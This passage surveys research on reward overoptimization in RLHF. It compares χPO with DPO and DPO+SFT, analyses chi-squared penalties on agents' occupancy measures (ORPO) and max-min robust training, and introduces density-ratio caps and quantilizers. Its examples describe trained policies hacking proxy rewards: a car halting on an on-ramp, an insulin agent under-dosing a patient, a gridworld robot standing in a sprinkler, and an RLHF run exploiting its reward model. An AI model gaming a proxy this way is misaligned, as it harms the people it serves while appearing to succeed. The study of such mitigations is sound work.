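As in DPO, the constant for the prompt cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses. χPO therefore trains the policy to minimize, over the recorded preference pairs, the average of

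−log σ(β[w₊ + log w₊] − β[w₋ + log w₋]),

where w₊ is the density ratio of the preferred response and w₋ that of the rejected one. DPO's loss is the same without the two bare w terms. χPO also clips the difference inside σ to between −2R and 2R, because a few enormous ratios could otherwise dominate.

The extra terms change the weights on the two responses in a pair during training. DPO raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight. In χPO the weights are 1 + w₊ and 1 + w₋. Both start at 2, but the weight on the rejected response falls towards 1 as that response becomes rarer, while the weight on the preferred response grows as that response becomes more common. This may help with a well-known problem in DPO, where the probability of preferred responses often falls during training along with that of rejected ones.

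### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem with no prompt and four possible responses. A learner receives n preference pairs sampled from the reference policy and must choose between two candidate reward functions. One is correct, and the other swaps the rewards of two rare responses, one excellent and one worthless. The table shows the case of n = 100 and β = 0.1, including the policies that result if the learner picks the wrong function.

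| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward | Policy under KL | Policy under the mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 93.4% |
| Excellent | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| Misjudged | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 59.6% | 2.9% |
| Poor | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 3.7% |

A hundred pairs contain 200 sampled responses, and there is a 13% chance that neither rare response is among them. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and no algorithm could identify the correct one or, therefore, the excellent response. But the safe response makes up half of all samples, so a good algorithm should at least come close to the reward of 0.5 from always giving it.

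DPO and χPO fit the same wrong reward function here and differ only in the policy they derive from it. The KL policy has an average true reward of 0.20, which is 0.30 below that of the safe response. With the mixed penalty, the shortfall is 0.03. The KL policy shifts probability to a response that doesn't appear in the data, so it gives the safe response less often than the reference policy did, even though the safe response wins most of its comparisons with the poor one.

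A larger β would help the KL policy in this example. These are the shortfalls in the same unlucky case for other coefficients:

| β | Shortfall under KL | Shortfall under the mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.033 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

When β is small, the KL policy shifts toward the misjudged response. When β is large, both policies stay so close to the reference that they keep giving the poor response, and the mixed-penalty policy does so more because its penalty is stronger at any given β. With β tuned separately for each, the KL policy does best at about 0.22, with a shortfall of 0.08, and the mixed-penalty policy at about 0.07, with a shortfall of 0.02.

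In this example, DPO fails only for β up to 1/(2 log n), or 0.109 when n is 100. In that range, the KL policy gives the misjudged response at least about half the time. With a well-chosen β above that threshold, the shortfall shrinks at a rate of roughly 1/√n as the data grow.

To show that no single β works well for both prompts, Huang and colleagues add a second, easier prompt. Its safe response has a reward only slightly higher than the others, by log 2/(2 log n), or 0.075 when n is 100, and the learned rewards are exact. The reference policy gives the safe response half the time. When β is above the threshold, such a small difference in reward has little effect, so the KL policy gives the safe response at most two-thirds of the time. A small β therefore reduces average reward by at least 1/16 because of the hard prompt, and a large one reduces it by at least about 0.04/log n because of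 the easy prompt.

Halving a shortfall proportional to 1/log n requires squaring n, the number of preference pairs, whereas halving one proportional to 1/√n requires only four times as many pairs. The 1/log n rate is a worst-case result, however. The construction makes the reward difference on the easy prompt smaller as n grows, so it doesn't show that DPO would improve this slowly on any one fixed task.

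### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

An alternative remedy keeps the KL penalty and adds a second loss that trains the policy to imitate good responses, as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls its version Regularized Preference Optimization, and others call the approach DPO+SFT.

Liu and colleagues motivate adding an imitation loss with an example that has three responses, a, b and c, and one recorded comparison, in which a beat b. DPO can minimize its loss by giving b zero probability, however it divides the rest between a and c. The trained policy may therefore produce c half the time, even if c is terrible. An extra loss for imitating a pushes the remaining probability toward a. Liu and colleagues also point out that β only scales the update DPO makes for each preference pair, while the imitation term changes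 the update's direction.

The theoretical algorithm behind the method is pessimistic. It looks for the policy that does best against an adversary, who picks a reward function that fits the preference data well but gives that policy a low score. For general classes of reward functions, the algorithm's shortfall provably shrinks like 1/√n, and the data need to cover only the comparator policy.

Running that algorithm directly on a language model is infeasible because it requires finding the worst reward function for each candidate policy. If the adversary instead chooses the reward function first, the best policy for each reward function has the familiar closed form, and the problem reduces to minimizing DPO's loss plus an imitation loss. Liu and colleagues prove that the order doesn't matter if the class of reward functions is "convex-like". Roughly, this means that for any weighted average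 of two reward functions in the class, the class also contains a function that is at least as good for the adversary, whatever the policy. Linear reward models meet this condition, and so does the class of all functions whose slope stays below some limit.

Huang and colleagues don't dispute the theorem, but they object that neural networks do not form a convex class, and they show that DPO+SFT can fail when the class is not convex. In the four-response example, the two reward functions are mirror images and the reference policy gives the two rare responses equal probability, so the imitation loss has the same value for both candidate policies. It can't break the tie, and DPO+SFT may return the same KL policy that gives the misjudged response 60% of the time. Imitating only the preferred responses in the data would not help, since neither rare response is among them.

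If the set of reward functions were convex, the learner could also consider blends of the two, such as the equal blend, which gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5. Every blend fits the data equally well, but the imitation loss would be lowest for the equal one, because it creates the least incentive to leave the reference policy. With n = 100 and β = 0.1, the resulting policy gives the safe response 97% of the time and each rare one about 1%. Its shortfall is 0.003, a tenth of χPO's. Plain DPO would still give no basis for choosing this blend over either of the original functions.

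The counterexample shows that DPO+SFT needs a condition on the reward class that χPO's guarantee does not require. It doesn't show that DPO+SFT fails on real language models, because a class of two functions is far from convex, while a large network can represent many functions between any two. Liu and colleagues report that their method beat plain DPO on two series of Zephyr chat models.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) proposed a related method in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. Huang and colleagues describe its guarantee as covering linear reward models, which are convex. But in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) interpret one factor in the theorem as still requiring all-policy coverage.

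### What the theorem for χPO guarantees

The guarantee compares the true average reward J of the learned policy π̂ with that of any comparator policy π*. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the shortfall J(π*) − J(π̂) is at most

V·e^(2R)·√[C(π*)·L/n] + β·C(π*) + V²·e^(4R)·L/(β·n),

where C(π*) is the coverage coefficient of the comparator, n is the number of preference pairs, and L is log(|Π|/δ), with |Π| the number of policies that the model could represent. (Standard arguments extend this to infinitely many policies.) With the best β for a given comparator, only the first term remains.

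The bound does not depend on the coverage coefficient of the learned policy. In the four-response example, the policy that always gives the safe response has a coefficient of 2, so χPO is guaranteed to do nearly as well or better with relatively few preference pairs. The policy that always gives the excellent response has a coefficient of 200, and with 100 pairs the guarantee relative to that policy is too weak to be useful. Known bounds for DPO depend on the largest coefficient of any policy in the class.

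The theorem assumes that both responses in every pair come from the reference policy and that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and R. It also assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy under the mixed penalty and that, for every policy in the class, the implicit rewards β(w + log w) of any two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V.

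This last assumption limits every density ratio to roughly V/β, and all-policy coverage requires the same kind of limit. Huang and colleagues argue that the limit is harmless under their penalty. The optimal policy already has ratios below 1 + R/β, so one can discard every policy with larger ratios without losing it. Under KL, the optimal policy may have ratios near exp(R/β), so discarding policies with ratios that large might discard the optimum. Huang and colleagues also note that using the bound on the ratios directly would give a weaker theorem than theirs.

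The factor e^(2R) grows quickly with R, from about 7 at R = 1 to about 22,000 at R = 5. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is better by 5, the worse one wins only 0.7% of comparisons, so it takes many comparisons to distinguish a difference of 5 from one of 6. Earlier guarantees for learning from preferences have the same weakness, so it is no reason to prefer DPO. Because the factor can be so large, we can use the theorem to see how the shortfall depends on coverage and data, but not to predict its size.

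### How the penalty cancels the error

The proof starts from the accuracy of the implicit rewards on the data. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the learned reward differences between pairs of responses from the reference policy. Standard maximum likelihood results show that ε² shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the average error under another policy π by about √C(π) · ε.

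χPO never explicitly maximizes a penalized reward, so the next step is to show that it does so implicitly. The learned policy defines an implicit reward β(w + log w) for each response. Because w + log w is the derivative of the function behind the mixed penalty, the learned policy satisfies the condition for being optimal under that penalty, given its own implicit reward. Its penalized score is therefore at least as high as the comparator's.

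It follows that the shortfall in true reward is at most the sum of two quantities, both measured relative to the reference policy:

- how much the penalized score underrates the comparator, which is at most √C(π*) · ε plus the penalty on the comparator, itself at most 1.5β · C(π*),
- how much the penalized score overrates the learned policy, which is at most √C(π̂) · ε − (β/2) · [C(π̂) − 1].

C(π̂) could be very large if the policy has moved towards rare responses. But the error grows only with the square root of C(π̂), while the penalty grows linearly. The error minus the penalty is greatest when √C(π̂) = ε/β, where it equals ε²/(2β) + β/2, so the second quantity cannot exceed this value however far the learned policy strays.

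Adding everything up gives a shortfall of at most

√C(π*) · ε + 2β · C(π*) + ε²/(2β).

The middle term, proportional to β, is the bias from penalizing a good comparator for differing from the reference policy. The last term, proportional to 1/β, is the overoptimization that the penalty fails to prevent. Setting β to about ε/√C(π*) gives all three terms the same order of magnitude. This choice depends on the comparator's coverage, which developers don't know. If they instead make β proportional to 1/√n, the bound grows with C(π*) rather than its square root.

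A KL penalty cannot cancel the error in the same way. The policy that raises a one-in-a-million response to 1% has a coverage coefficient of about 101, so its average error may be as large as 10ε. Its KL divergence is only 0.082 nats, so a KL penalty needs a β of at least about 120ε to offset this error. Half its chi-squared divergence is 50, so a chi-squared penalty needs only β = 0.2ε. The difference is larger for rarer responses, and any β large enough for the KL penalty to offset the error would also make the bias large.

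The same argument works with a separate reward model, where the penalty needs no KL term because the reward doesn't have to be inferred from the policy. Huang and colleagues analyse a version in which an algorithm such as PPO subtracts β · w/(1 + ηw) from each response's proxy reward, where η is a small positive number. This penalty is close to βw for moderate ratios but never exceeds β/η. With the largest η their theorem allows, β/(8R), that ceiling is eight times the reward range. The ceiling stops a few extreme ratios from dominating the estimated penalty, and it removes V from the guarantee. Their experiments test only χPO, not this version.

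### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO and DPO on TL;DR, a summarization dataset with about 93,000 training preference pairs. The reference policy was Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to write summaries. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries of 512 texts with the summaries in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, averaged over three random seeds, with standard errors.

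| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The first row is a standard DPO configuration, where the difference between the two methods is within the noise. χPO does better with longer training or a weaker penalty. At the lower β, DPO collapses completely while χPO still wins about half its comparisons. The experiment is therefore evidence that χPO is more robust to these changes, but it gives little reason to think that χPO produces better summaries than a carefully tuned DPO. Long training also hurts χPO, which lost more than eight points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05.

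Comparing the methods at equal β also favours χPO when β is small, because the same coefficient gives it a stronger penalty. χPO's KL divergence from the reference policy was indeed much lower than DPO's in these runs. DPO might have performed better with a larger β, which the experiment did not include. In the four-response example, tuning each method separately reduced χPO's advantage from ninefold to fourfold at n = 100.

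Judging by the listed settings, five of the six χPO results in the table use a softer link than w + log w, with the fourth root of w in place of w. For long responses, w is extremely volatile because the ratios of the individual tokens multiply. Huang and colleagues found that this could make training unstable, and that the softer link sometimes worked better. They chose between the two links by a small grid search, which also covered the weight on the KL part.

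This substitution greatly weakens the penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the largest possible ratio rises from about 20 to between roughly 16,000 and 150,000, depending on the weight on KL. This is still thousands of times lower than the 485 million under KL alone. Huang and colleagues say their proof carries over to such intermediate penalties, with a slower rate of improvement as data accumulate. The experiment is therefore decent evidence for penalties stronger than KL but weak evidence for chi-squared in particular.

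Explanations of what goes wrong in DPO also differ. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that studies of overoptimization in DPO mostly concern overfitting to the training pairs, a different problem from a policy exploiting a reward model. Huang and colleagues attribute overoptimization, which they regard as distinct from overfitting, to responses that the data don't cover. A decline over repeated passes through the same pairs is compatible with either explanation, so this experiment can't distinguish between them.

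### Results on larger models

Barla and colleagues tested χPO on two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, as a baseline for their own method, PEPO. PEPO splits the preference data into separate parts, trains a DPO-style policy on each, and favours responses to which all the policies assign high probability. If one policy assigns too much probability to a response, the others probably won't, so the combined policy rarely produces it.

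All methods used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, for training. Llama-3-70B then judged how often each trained model beat the model it started from on 805 prompts. These results are from each method's best stage of training.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| χPO | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO+SFT | 69.7% | 72.4% |

χPO clearly outperformed DPO+SFT on Mistral and roughly matched it on Llama, so its advantage over that rival is at least not confined to a contrived example. Its own defeat by PEPO is less informative than it looks. Barla and colleagues ran a single random seed, and gave χPO one setting, β = 0.1, while trying several ensemble sizes for PEPO. Since the table reports each method at its peak, it also says little about resistance to long training, which was χPO's main strength on the summarization task.

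χPO's guarantee does not apply to this comparison anyway. The responses in UltraFeedback come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and the theorem requires them to come from the reference policy. *SquareχPO* (2025) relaxes a different assumption, extending χPO to preference labels that are corrupted or that must stay private.

Barla and colleagues studied the mismatch between data and reference policy on its own, in a problem with three responses where the best one made up 93% of the data. When the reference policy matched the data, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. When they switched to a reference policy that gave the best response a probability of only 0.025%, χPO failed, even with a β of 0.001.

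The linear limit on the density ratio explains the failure. Always giving the best response would require a ratio of 4,000, but its reward was 0.5 higher than the others', so the mixed penalty limited its ratio to about 500. Even if the policy had learned the rewards perfectly, it could have given that response only about 12% of the time. A KL penalty with the same β and rewards would have let the policy give it almost always.

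## Chi-squared penalties on the states an agent visits

χPO limits how far a model's responses to a given prompt can shift. An agent that drives a car or doses insulin takes many actions in a row, and each action affects the situations it faces later. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore put the chi-squared penalty on the states and actions an agent visits over time instead of on its choices within each state. Their analysis covers hand-written proxy rewards as well as learned ones.

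### Correlated proxies

The analysis uses a policy's occupancy measure μ, which is the discounted share of time the policy spends taking each action in each state. A discount factor γ just below 1 gives later steps slightly less weight. A policy's average reward is the reward averaged over its occupancy measure, so the earlier formulas apply with the density ratio w = μ_π/μ_ref.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as the proxy. Under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the cars are optimized for average speed, one of them stops permanently on the on-ramp. Highway traffic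 no longer has to slow down for merging cars, so average speed rises while the commutes of the drivers stuck behind the stopped car grow without limit.

Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimizing a correlated proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. The definition excludes scores that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. It also allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount in states the reference policy never reaches. Under an earlier, much stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, only a rescaled copy of the true reward counts as unhackable.

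A reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's behaviour is also correlated with the true reward there. If its mean squared error on that behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε.

### A lower bound on the true reward

To compare the two rewards, we standardize each one by subtracting its average under the reference policy and dividing by its standard deviation there. Call the results Z for the true reward and Z̃ for the proxy. Then

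Z̃ = r·Z + √(1 − r²)·U,

where U is the part of the proxy that has nothing to do with the true reward. Under the reference policy, U has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with Z.

Now let g be the average of Z̃ under a new policy, which is its gain in proxy reward. Part of g comes from the true reward and the rest from U. As with reward error earlier, the average of U can rise by at most √chi-squared, here taken between the two occupancy measures. Subtracting that worst case gives

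true gain ≥ (1/r) · [g − √(1 − r²) · √chi-squared],

with both gains in standard deviations. For a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38.

The proxy gain can't exceed √chi-squared, so with a chi-squared of 1, the bound is at most 0.5 when r is 0.8 and at most about 0.10 when r is 0.2. A weaker correlation therefore lowers the highest value the bound can reach, even though the bound divides by r.

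Maximizing this bound is the same as maximizing the proxy reward minus λ·√chi-squared, where λ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy times √(1 − r²). The bound is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that fully maximizes it can't be worse than the reference, but it may be no better. For every r, Laidlaw and colleagues construct one environment where no policy has a positive bound even though some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards, and another where maximizing the bound yields the best possible policy.

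An improvement is guaranteed only if g exceeds √(1 − r²)·√chi-squared, which becomes harder as optimization gets stronger. Suppose the proxy is normally distributed under the reference policy and the new policy keeps only the highest-scoring share of states and actions. Keeping the top half guarantees an improvement if r is above 0.60. For the top tenth, r must be above 0.81, and for the top hundredth, above 0.96.

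### How small changes in actions add up

The usual RLHF penalty compares the trained and reference policies' action probabilities in each state and averages the result over the states visited. In the glucose simulator, where an agent doses insulin for a patient with diabetes, this penalty can stay small even when the policy harms the patient. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy because the proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. Its action probabilities stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

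They prove that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement. The result covers KL, chi-squared and every other divergence in the same family, with any increasing function applied to the average. For each such penalty and each r below 1, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalized objective while its true reward falls below the reference policy's. The proof uses four states, which the table shows for r = 0.8 and γ = 0.99.

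| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Time under the reference policy | Time under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | 5% | 6.7% |

The agent's only real choice is whether to leave state 3 for state 4, from which it can't return. The reference policy leaves with a probability of 1% per step and the new policy with 2%. This lowers the average true reward by 0.033 and raises the proxy by the same amount. The KL divergence averaged over time is 0.00013 nats, so a KL penalty needs a β of about 250 to cancel the gain in the proxy. With γ = 0.999 and leaving probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the true reward falls by the same amount, but β must be about 2,600.

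By contrast, the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is about 0.011 in both cases. With λ = 0.6, the value the theory gives here, the penalty is 0.063, which is larger than the proxy gain.

The proof depends on averaging the divergence over time. If we add up the discounted divergences instead, the total is about 0.013 nats in both cases, and a single β of 2.6 is enough. Within any one environment, however, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, so tuning β compensates for the difference. The practical drawback of action penalties is that they penalize a harmless shift in actions as much as an equally large shift that leads somewhere dangerous. A β high enough to prevent the dangerous shift may also prevent useful changes.

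In single-turn chat, a divergence between occupancy measures has the same value as that divergence between action distributions. The state is the prompt, which comes from a dataset whatever the policy does, and the response ends the episode, so the ratio of occupancy measures is π/π_ref. For KL, the equivalence also holds when each token counts as a separate action and the per-token divergences are summed, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The equivalence fails once a user or a tool can reply unpredictably between the model's turns. Laidlaw and colleagues expected occupancy penalties to matter for such agents, but their language-model experiment was single-turn.

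### Estimating the density ratio with a classifier

A language model computes the probability of each response, but nobody can directly calculate how often an agent will reach a given state in a complex environment. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), therefore estimates the ratio from samples. Each round has four steps.

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and record the states and actions of both.
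2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell which policy each state and action came from. If both policies supply equal numbers of samples, the log-odds of an ideal discriminator equal log w. A sample that it attributes to the current policy with 90% confidence has a ratio of 9.
3. Average w − 1 over the current policy's samples to estimate chi-squared.
4. Subtract λ·w/√chi-squared from each sample's proxy reward, and update the policy with PPO.

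The discriminator outputs log w, so small errors in a large output become large errors in w. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore clip the penalty and discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating chi-squared. Without clipping, numerical errors stopped training. A clipping limit ten times higher or lower made little difference. However, clipping stops the penalty from growing at the largest ratios, where the theory relies on it most.

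### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues used three environments besides traffic and glucose. In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown levels and the proxy leaves out their political cost. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. The RLHF task trains a 1.4-billion-parameter model against a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model provides the true reward.

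The reference policies for the three simulators imitated a standard model of human driving, an insulin controller and a mix of real and hand-written lockdown strategies. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with each method at its best penalty weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
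|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
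| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the policy ended far below the reference in every environment. Performance depended more on what the penalty compared than on which divergence it used. In the glucose task, comparing states and actions instead of actions alone raised the true reward from about −74 to about −48 under either divergence. Action penalties gave no clear improvement on the reference in the glucose or pandemic tasks. In traffic, however, chi-squared on states alone barely beat the reference and did worse than both action penalties.

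When applied to states and actions together, chi-squared beat KL in all four control tasks, but by a wide margin only in the gridworld. It did better than KL in four of the other nine comparisons. KL on states gave the best pandemic result, −10.24 with a standard deviation of 0.54, compared with −10.68 and a standard deviation of 0.15 for chi-squared. This closed only about a fifth of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. In traffic and glucose, the best penalties closed about 85% of that gap.

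The two RLHF results are within each other's spread, with standard deviations of 0.07 for chi-squared and 0.27 for KL. The better argument for chi-squared there is reliability. It beat the reference policy at every penalty weight tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so at only two neighbouring weights. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models with the reference, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs won between 12% and 54% of the time, a wide range because one of them had hacked the reward.

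Choosing the best weight for each method required the true reward, which developers wouldn't have. The theory also gives less guidance than it appears to. In each of the four control tasks, the best chi-squared occupancy penalty had a λ of 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation, but the formula gives that value only when the correlation is about 0.98.

### Optimizing against every correlated reward

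*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from the same assumption and solves for the worst case exactly. Its max-min method trains the policy to maximize its lowest average reward across all reward functions that have a correlation of r with the proxy.

They find the worst reward function with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument gives the same bound. We can split the true reward instead of the proxy:

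Z = r·Z̃ + √(1 − r²)·W,

where W is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. The squared changes in the averages of Z̃ and W can add up to no more than chi-squared. The proxy gain already uses g² of that total, so the average of W can fall by at most √(chi-squared − g²). Hence

true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(chi-squared − g²).

In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the gain accounts for 0.81 of the chi-squared and leaves 0.19. The bound is 0.72 − 0.6 × √0.19, or about 0.46, compared with 0.38 before. The older bound is looser because it allows for the policy's entire departure from the reference going towards exploiting errors, even though part of it went towards raising the proxy. The new bound is the tightest possible given only r, g and chi-squared, since some reward function in the set reaches it.

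The max-min bound guarantees a larger improvement than the older bound and can rank policies differently, but both guarantee some improvement for exactly the same policies. Squaring both sides shows that each bound is positive only when g exceeds √(1 − r²)·√chi-squared.

Liu and colleagues also propose a linear version for cases where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. Assuming this form rules out many implausible reward functions, so training can be less cautious. Developers can also use the worst-case weights to see which features a policy is exploiting.

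Part of their criticism is about ORPO's implementation. Its discriminator receives only a few updates per round, so it underestimates some very large ratios. In the traffic environment, the ORPO policy spent 0.038% of its time in states and actions that the reference policy never visited. Training the discriminator for longer cut this to 0.018%, and the max-min policy spent no time in them.

The next table compares the methods on true reward and worst-case reward. Worst-case reward is measured in standard deviations from the reference policy and excludes trajectories that the reference policy doesn't cover. The reference policy's worst-case reward is zero by construction.

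| Task and measure | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO with longer discriminator training | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, true reward | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Traffic, worst case | 0 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic, true reward | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Pandemic, worst case | 0 | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Glucose, true reward (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
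| Glucose, worst case | 0 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Gridworld, true reward | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Gridworld, worst case | 0 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| RLHF, true reward | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 |
| RLHF, worst case | 0 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |

The RLHF comparison had no ORPO run with longer discriminator training.

The max-min policy had the best worst case in every environment except the gridworld, but ORPO had the higher true reward in traffic, the gridworld and RLHF. Liu and colleagues could apply the linear version only to traffic, where it scored −675, and the pandemic, where it had the best result, −9.90.

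Every worst case in the table is negative except the reference policy's, so none of the trained policies is guaranteed to improve on it. The reference policy scores higher than all of them on the max-min criterion, so training never came close to the maximum of its own objective. The true rewards mostly improved anyway, because the true reward function is much more favorable to these policies than the worst one that fits the correlation.

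Results also depend heavily on the r that developers assume. Liu and colleagues trained both methods with nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9, converting each into the matching penalty weight for ORPO. This table shows how many of the nine settings produced a policy that beat the reference policy on true reward.

| Task | Max-min | ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 2 | 7 |
| Pandemic | 3 | 2 |
| Glucose | 3 | 6 |
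| Gridworld | 5 | 0 |

Max-min training with r = 0.1 ended well below the reference in all four tasks. In theory, assuming too low a correlation should only make the policy more cautious, so this result suggests errors in the estimated density ratios or in the optimization. ORPO's zero in the gridworld is unexplained. Its true reward stayed below 1 at every weight from 0.021 to 0.05, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues reported about 8.6 at a weight of 0.025 and 8.0 at 0.05.

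One practical advantage of max-min training is that developers can compare settings by their worst-case reward without knowing the true reward. In all five tasks, the setting Liu and colleagues selected beat the reference policy. They suggest starting from a moderate r of 0.3 or 0.4 when the correlation is unknown, but those values produced policies far worse than the reference in the pandemic and glucose tasks. They also describe a safer option, which is to obtain true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, calculate a confidence interval for r and use its lower end.

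### Tests by other researchers

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used the best penalties from *Correlated Proxies* as a baseline on the four control tasks. Its own method corrects the proxy instead of limiting the policy. It repeatedly collects preferences between the current policy's behaviour and the reference policy's, and uses them to learn a correction that mainly lowers proxy rewards that were too high.

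The repaired rewards led to better policies than the penalties did. However, the repair method used preferences simulated from the true reward, while the penalized policies were trained with only the original proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also made the gridworld harder and deliberately used weak reference policies, some trained on only a handful of demonstrations. Penalties need a capable reference policy to work well. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a modest amount of new feedback can help more than a better penalty, but it provides little evidence about which penalty is best.

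*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests more directly whether any penalty weight could have worked. For each of several gridworlds, the researchers trained a safe policy, a policy that hacks the observed reward and a good policy trained on the true reward. They searched for a weight at which an ORPO-style objective ranks the good policy above the other two. The weight has to be low enough that the good policy beats the safe one, but high enough that the hacking policy loses more from the penalty than it gains in reward.

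Often no such weight existed. With the square root of chi-squared as the penalty and one method of turning the learned values into policies, a suitable weight existed for all ten seeds in one gridworld and for none in the other three. With another method, a suitable weight existed for 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of seeds in the four gridworlds. The test ranks only three fixed policies, so penalized training might still have found a fourth that improved on the safe one. But a penalty on distance can't separate the good policy from the hacking policy when the good one goes just as far from familiar states.

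## Capping how much likelier any response can become

Under a penalty, a high enough proxy reward can still justify a large increase in a response's probability. A cap on the density ratio rules this out. No response may become more than M times as likely as it was under the reference policy, whatever its score. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

average cost under π = average of w · cost under π_ref ≤ M × (average cost under π_ref).

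Suppose one in 10,000 reference responses contains dangerous advice. Under a cap of 10, at most one in 1,000 of the new policy's responses can contain it, even if the reward model gives such advice its highest scores. More generally, a cap of M is enough if developers could tolerate M times the reference policy's average harm, even if they don't know what the harm is or how it varies between responses.

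The cap also limits the average amount by which the reward model overrates the policy's responses. In the running example, a one-in-a-million response scores 1 but should score 0, so the average overrating is 0.000001 under the reference policy and at most 0.00001 under a cap of 10. That cap also keeps chi-squared at or below 9, since the average of w can't exceed its largest value. But a chi-squared bound of 9 by itself would allow an average overrating of 0.003.

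### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is the policy with the highest proxy reward under such a cap. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced the idea, which comes from MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts with a reference distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples one from the top fraction q of that distribution. Every action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and every other action gets zero probability. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the reference distribution when q is 10%, and at most 100 times when q is 1%.

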